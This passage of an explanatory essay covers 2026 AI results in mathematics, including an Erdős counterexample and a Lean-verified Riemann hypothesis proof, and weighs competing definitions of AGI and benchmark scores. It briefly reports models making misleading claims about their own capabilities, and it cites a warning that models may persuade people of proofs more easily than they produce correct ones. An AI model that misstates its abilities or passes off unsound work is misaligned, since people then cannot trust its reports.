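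### What the model did and what people added

OpenAI says the model was general-purpose, with no special training in mathematics and no software to guide its search for proofs. The company gave it a collection of Erdős problems. According to Alon and colleagues, it produced the mathematics of this proof "in one shot", and people then improved the explanation using Codex, another OpenAI system. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Lijie Chen ran the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the result.

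The outside mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. The model had used many primes, for example, and Sawin realised that one was enough. Other researchers translated the argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version that assumes two theorems from earlier publications. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Thomas Bloom, Sawin and colleagues have since used similar techniques to solve another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture.

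OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought. Arul Shankar, who also contributed to the paper, reports that most of the model's thoughts were attempts to build a counterexample. It went quickly through ideas from many areas until a paragraph beginning "Suppose optimistically that", then worked out the details methodically. Outsiders can't run the steps test on a summary, although the process described sounds like a mathematician at work.

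### From counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis

The mathematician Timothy Gowers misunderstood the news and spent an evening believing that the model had proved Erdős right. Learning that it had found a counterexample was "a big relief". He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but he expected a proof to need a major new idea.

Some later results were also counterexamples. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. In September an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems worth $1 million each, by proving that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down even when the force on the fluid is smooth. The model used an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa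 had developed. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports a dispute over the proof's origins, in which OpenAI denied all allegations.

Models also proved results that don't rest on a counterexample. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this bound to 240. GPT-6 Astra helped lower it to 186. In October, OpenAI released 706 results at once, according to Williams.

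The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of a certain function lie on one line, apart from some that mathematicians already understand. This limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. In August, Claude tried to prove it and failed, but Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the proven share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* commented that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. A proof of a weaker version followed in October and is the subject of Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search, starting from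 a simpler setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the Lean and Mathlib communities checked it within a day. They confirmed that the hypothesis was stated correctly, that the code compiled, and that it proved exactly that statement. Several independent programs then checked the proof, including two that come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

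### Is it retrieval?

Kambhampati's account of approximate retrieval implies that the model assembled the unit distance proof from things it remembered. The proof fits this description fairly well. Alon and colleagues trace its crucial ideas to three earlier lines of work, and others had already used similar sequences of number systems to design codes and pack spheres. Even Bubeck said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

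But mathematicians also combine known techniques, and if that isn't reasoning, a good deal of published mathematics isn't reasoning either. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, believes a group with the same expertise would have found the counterexample if somebody had asked them to look for one. They would have used much the same theorems.

The model also had to choose which ideas to combine, and similarity to earlier work was a poor guide, since the closest generalisation of Erdős's grid gives no improvement. Earlier researchers had proved a theorem that would have made its argument easier, but the model used a weaker version of their method. This suggests that it adapted the method to the problem, though it may have recalled the earlier work imperfectly. Its paper also didn't cite some closely related work. Wood points out that we would normally take this as a sign that a person had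 made the discovery independently, but that a model is "in some sense" familiar with all of that work.

Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find it. If the hints amount to k yes-or-no choices, someone without them could try all 2^k combinations. Ten choices give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid and try increasingly large number systems. Gowers thinks this list is fairly short, and that a persistent system with a vast knowledge of mathematics has an advantage on such problems. On this view, routine recombination and deep insight differ only in degree. Gowers also expected AI to solve problems soon that would be harder to explain away.

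The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that people prize some unsolved problems because they expect a proof to need new mathematics or a new connection between fields. The Riemann hypothesis may be one of these problems. The choice of problem also counts against the idea that AI solves only famous problems that happen to suit it, because, as Eliezer Yudkowsky observed, people had named this one in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

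But nobody yet knows what ideas the proof contains. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The proof is strong evidence of what Alpöge and Claude can achieve together, but until mathematicians understand it, they can tell little from it about how Claude contributed.

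Kambhampati accepts that the models work, but thinks training on checkable problems, such as proofs and programs, teaches them to imitate successful steps without giving them a general way to reason. Ordinary software also often guides and checks the models. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, relies on Lean to check its proofs.

Bubeck replies that OpenAI's model found the unit distance proof without Lean, by reasoning "like a human would". This answers the point about software but not the one about training, because a model can work without a checker after learning from millions of checked attempts. Such training doesn't rule out reasoning, since students also learn from marked exercises. But it makes success in mathematics weaker evidence about subjects where answers are harder to check.

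### Why proofs and sums come apart

Differences in models and test conditions partly explain why AI systems have proved theorems but also got arithmetic wrong. GPT-5.2, which got 127 × 82 wrong, came out five months before the unit distance result, and Sato had told it to give only the answer. By June 2026, the best public models could multiply nine-digit numbers in at least one informal check.

A model looking for a proof also has more room for error than one that must give a sum immediately, which has only one attempt and can't correct it. It can try hundreds of ideas that don't work, as the unit distance model apparently did, and needs only one that does. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and a checker can recognise it, 5,000 attempts have a 99% chance of producing a proof.

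A proof can also be correct without being efficient, whereas a single wrong digit makes the answer to a sum wrong. The model that worked on the unit distance problem used more primes and a more complicated sequence of number systems than it needed, but its argument still worked because it only had to beat Erdős's bound by some fixed margin.

Every step of a long proof must be right, and checking each step makes that far easier to achieve. If a model gets 99% of steps right, its chance of writing a 10,000-step proof without a mistake is practically zero. If a checker rejects each wrong step and the model can try again, it needs only about 10,100 attempts to get through all the steps. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days, checking one another's statements as they went. Anthropic says people wrote none of the mathematics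 and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

People also expect far fewer successes from a mathematician working on famous open problems than from a calculator doing sums. Solving even one such problem in a hundred would be outstanding. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say how many of the other Erdős problems its model failed to solve. Wood warns that the published proof doesn't show "all the times AI has claimed to have a proof" and been wrong, and that it will often be easier for models to convince people than to produce a correct argument.

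## Whether AGI has been reached

AGI covers the whole range of mental work, so a model that can prove theorems may still fall short of it. OpenAI did not claim that o1 was AGI. Two years later its president, Greg Brockman, came close to claiming that GPT-6 Astra was, after OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Days later Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

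Brockman pointed to Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and its skill at using a computer. But ARC Prize, which runs that test, warned against treating such a score as proof of AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that outside researchers attributed Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. That explanation fits ARC-AGI-3 poorly, because the settings that raised Astra's score there contain nothing about the test's games.

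Neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", but a contract has also depended on it. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology first in its products until OpenAI declared AGI, and an expert panel would have to verify the declaration, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Such a panel would need a definition, and the main candidates differ on whether AGI has been reached.

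### Work that people pay for

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that this definition includes a value judgement, because what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If nurses' pay doubled, for example, nursing would make up more of the economy, and an AI system that can't nurse would be further from AGI even though the system hadn't changed.

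OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly also considered a simpler threshold for AGI, $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object in *A Definition of AGI* that a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

The charter's definition is at least open to evidence. OpenAI published these scores when it released Astra:

| Test | OpenAI's category | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
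|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Academic | 83.0% | 73.2% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Computer use | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Computer use | 53.6% | 55.5% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1% | 26.9% | 41.4% |

Astra solved nearly all the hard mathematics problems it was tested on, but it failed more than half of AutomationBench. The OSWorld figure covers only tasks that work without the internet and includes partial credit, so the share of these tasks that Astra completed in full is at most 72.6% and probably lower.

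OpenAI gives no human scores for the same tests, so these scores don't show that Astra is worse than an office worker. People might also fail many of the tasks. But the charter requires a system to outperform people at most valuable work, and the table doesn't show that Astra does. The gap is closing quickly in some areas. Astra scored more than twice as high on AutomationBench as GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, although the gains in computer use were much smaller.

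Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. METR's tests that month suggest that even the best models still do better on work that a program can score than on work that needs judgement.

### Breadth and performance

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework from Google DeepMind, separates the breadth of a system's abilities from how well it performs, and grades performance by percentiles. A chess program that beats every human player performs very well but has almost no breadth, while a chatbot that can discuss law, write verse and plan a holiday has breadth even if it does them all rather badly. On this scale AGI comes in degrees and needn't arrive on a particular day. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, complains that the framework is vague about breadth, since it specifies only a "wide range" of tasks.

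If breadth is the criterion, AGI may have been reached several years ago. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, as saying "We got AGI when we started to have language". Predicting the next word is a single task, but doing it well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, and the resulting model can attempt almost anything a user can put into words. In people, language is more separate from other abilities. Some patients with brain damage lose the ability to speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music.

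Other researchers require more than breadth. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI research, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than a person reads. This is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency, which puts a model trained on much of the internet at a large disadvantage. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the field, has used Astra and says it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. He means this as a criticism, but a system that can do what an accomplished researcher can do would meet several proposed definitions of AGI.

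The consultancy Forrester applied its own four-stage scale. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026) concludes that Astra meets the definition of the first stage, which Forrester had published 13 months earlier. The definition requires effective work within one domain under close supervision. This is useful for a business to know about, but it leaves out most of what people usually mean by "general", and "under close supervision" is nearly the opposite of the charter's "autonomous".

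### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a definition that people could measure. By their definition, an AGI has at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. To decide which abilities that involves, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of test results by finding out which scores tend to rise and fall together. The theory underlies most modern intelligence tests. The researchers adapted it into ten abilities and gave each a maximum of 10%:

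| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a word problem about pens | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
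| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

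By this definition, GPT-5 was clearly not AGI. The score for on-the-spot reasoning rose from 0% to 7% during the period when OpenAI introduced o1, but the score for long-term memory storage stayed at 0%.

The meaning of a score depends on the examples as well as the heading. GPT-4 got full marks for arithmetic, although it solved only 59% of the three-digit multiplications in *Faith and Fate*. Hendrycks and colleagues mean the kind of arithmetic an adult needs for a word problem, so full marks don't imply a reliable method for larger numbers.

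The total depends on choices that the psychological theory doesn't settle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that whoever applies the definition still has to decide how to adapt human tests to machines and how to weight and combine the abilities. If we left out memory storage, GPT-5 would have 57 of 90 points, or 63%. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. If we took that literally and used the lowest score as the total, GPT-5 would get 0%. They acknowledge that the total can mislead, since a system with 90% and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

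The human standard is also demanding. A score of 100% describes someone highly proficient in every area tested, which the paper distinguishes from having a degree. Many educated adults would therefore not meet this standard for AGI.

Their paper predates Astra by almost a year. Astra would surely score higher than GPT-5 on reasoning, given its results on ARC-AGI-3, but a high score there would add only three points to the total. Most of the 43 points GPT-5 missed were in memory, perception and speed.

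### A bet on ten tasks

Gary Marcus, one of the many co-authors of that definition, used a different one in a December 2024 bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Brundage staked $20,000 for charity against Marcus's $2,000.

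| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; translate mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

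AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human help. Brundage and Marcus left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics. A panel of judges will decide, and the deadline is the end of 2027.

AI systems have made the most progress on the last of the ten tasks. Claude agents have translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, though the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest progress on the video game task, but the benchmark contains only small grid games, while the task requires playing "almost any" game. The Riemann hypothesis result might have qualified as a Nobel-quality discovery if Alpöge had not guided the search. The unit distance proof needed less help, but even Bubeck said that it contained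 nothing fundamentally new.

Requiring eight out of ten is also stricter than it sounds, because AI systems that can't write prizewinning books or screenplays must succeed at everything else, including making a Nobel-quality discovery.

Marcus cited the ten tasks in his reply to Huang, and AGI Society includes them in a table that compares Astra with a long list of proposed tests. Some entries show how little anyone has tested Astra itself. The table has evidence only from earlier GPT models for Turing's conversation test and for the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain.

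AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. A more capable internal OpenAI model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it, so the proof can't count as evidence that Astra is AGI. The bet has a similar rule, which allows some tailoring to each task but not ten completely separate systems.

### The standard we apply to people

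Hardly anyone could do eight of those ten tasks. In February 2026, seven months before Astra, Chen, Belkin and colleagues used this kind of observation to argue that AGI was already here, in a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They argued that people who deny it hold machines to a higher standard than they hold other people.

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, sets out their argument. General intelligence requires breadth (abilities in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in those areas). It doesn't require perfection or mastery of everything, since no person has either. It also doesn't require a mind that works like ours.

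Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three levels, from least to most demanding. At the lowest level, a system can hold an ordinary conversation. In a March 2025 experiment, judges choosing between GPT-4.5 and a human took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. At the next level, a system can win olympiad gold medals and solve doctoral-level problems in several fields. At the highest level, it can make revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever do. Chen and colleagues argue that the best models had reached the first two levels, which is more than we require before calling a person intelligent.

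The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, he imagines an enormous table that lists a good reply to every possible input. The table would pass any written test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. When a person gives a good answer, we also know that a human brain produced it, which makes it much safer to infer intelligence.

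Such a table is impossible in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible inputs of 100 tokens, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin knows this and says his point is conceptual. He is right that behaviour alone can't prove intelligence, so we also need evidence about how a model produces its answers. Researchers have some. Llama 3.1 8B uses the same few neurons to add numbers, months and hours, which is very different from looking up stored replies. People don't add this way either, so this evidence won't persuade anyone who thinks intelligence has to work as ours does.

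Daniel Story, another commenter, found a problem in the definition. Chen and colleagues start from the idea of a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Critics object that some of those tasks require a body. Chen and colleagues call this objection biased towards humans, although their own definition uses humans as the standard. They give the example of Stephen Hawking, whose physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. The same argument could be applied to eyesight, since blind people are obviously intelligent. But each group of human abilities set aside in this way weakens the claim that a model can do "almost all" of what people can do.

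### Looking more than once

Vision is a good test of that claim because current models do accept images. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether models can keep returning to a picture as they reason about it. People do this without noticing. To follow one rope through a tangle, you look at a crossing, decide which way the rope goes, and look again further along.

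The exam has 17 kinds of task, with five pictures for each. In one, a model has to list the labelled points along a rope in order. In others, it has to count the closed loops in a tangle or the fabric patches that match a template. A program draws random shapes, so the researchers know the right answer, and an image generator then turns the drawing into a photorealistic image. The shapes are too irregular to capture in a short description, so a model can't describe the picture once and then reason from the description.

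| | Correct answers | Average time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 96.1% | About half a minute |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 with code | 37.6% | 12.5 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 with code | 50.6% | 13.9 minutes |

GPT-5.5 scored highest of the models without tools, but it got no answers right on 11 of the 17 tasks. With reasoning switched off, it got 2.4%, the same score as when the researchers left out the pictures. Its highest reasoning setting raised the score by only eight points and cost almost a hundred times as much per picture. On three tasks that involved following a path, the models usually went wrong within the first two steps, and none completed a path in 18 runs of the exam.

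Code helped most with comparing shapes, because a program can cut out a template and measure it. It helped much less with following paths, and none of the coding agents counted the tangled loops correctly. The models also did not detect when their programs went wrong. In one maze, a program classified a shadowed hedge as a corridor, and Claude accepted the resulting route, although the mistake was easy to see in the picture.

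The exam is small, and Zhang and colleagues designed it around a suspected weakness, so 10.6% isn't a fair measure of how well models see in general. But three ordinary participants found the tasks easy, and an 85-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

Astra came out two months later, so the scores may no longer hold for the best models. It improved on at least one visual test, scoring 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, in which a model must find items on a computer screen, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But finding a button takes less repeated looking than following a rope. Images also caused most of the errors in Google DeepMind's exam of easy questions, which tested GPT-6.2 Astra among other models. The newest models probably handle images better than those of July, but vision remains a weak point.

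### What reasoning does not supply

A chain of thought can only use information the model has taken in. If a model tracing a rope misreads the second crossing, it will reach the wrong end even after thousands of tokens of sound reasoning. Models can therefore reason well without being generally intelligent.

To learn on the job, a model has to retain what it works out. Training sets its parameters and ordinary use doesn't change them, so what it works out in one session is lost unless some text carries it into the next. Developers therefore give models very long inputs or let them search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the lack of a real memory, and that long inputs can't handle work that builds up over days or weeks.

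That criticism is weaker than it was in 2025. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding passages in texts of roughly half a million to a million tokens. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can also keep notes when a session exceeds the amount of text it can take in at once, and it can search earlier parts of the session. Relying on notes is not in itself a sign of amnesia, since people do it too.

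But notes mostly preserve facts, while a person who does a job for months also gets better at it. A new bookkeeper gradually stops making certain mistakes and learns which clients send incomplete receipts. A model can write down which clients those are, but its skill stays the same until its developer trains it again. Forrester, which thinks AGI has arrived, says current models don't adapt to a person's preferences over months or build up shared context as a colleague does.

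The gap between Astra's scores with the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses also came from memory, since both ran the same model and only one kept the model's private reasoning.

Some critics also expect AGI to be reliable. To the complaint that models invent facts, Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories too. One reader of Daily Nous answered that a philosophy professor can usually say where their own knowledge runs out, whereas a language model's mistakes are hard to predict. Astra has improved in this respect, as OpenAI found that it makes misleading claims about its own capabilities about a third as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Chen and colleagues have the stronger argument about intelligence, since people who are often confidently wrong still count as intelligent. The objection is more serious for paid work, because if nobody can tell which answers are wrong, someone has to check them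 all, and the system is no longer autonomous.

Whether the most impressive results of 2026 count as evidence of AGI also depends on whether the definition requires autonomy. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), published a week after the announcement of the Riemann proof, observes that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and have to make sense of the results. Chen and colleagues don't think this matters. They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked but could still count as intelligent. But OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of autonomous systems, so an oracle that waits for questions would not qualify, however good its answers were.
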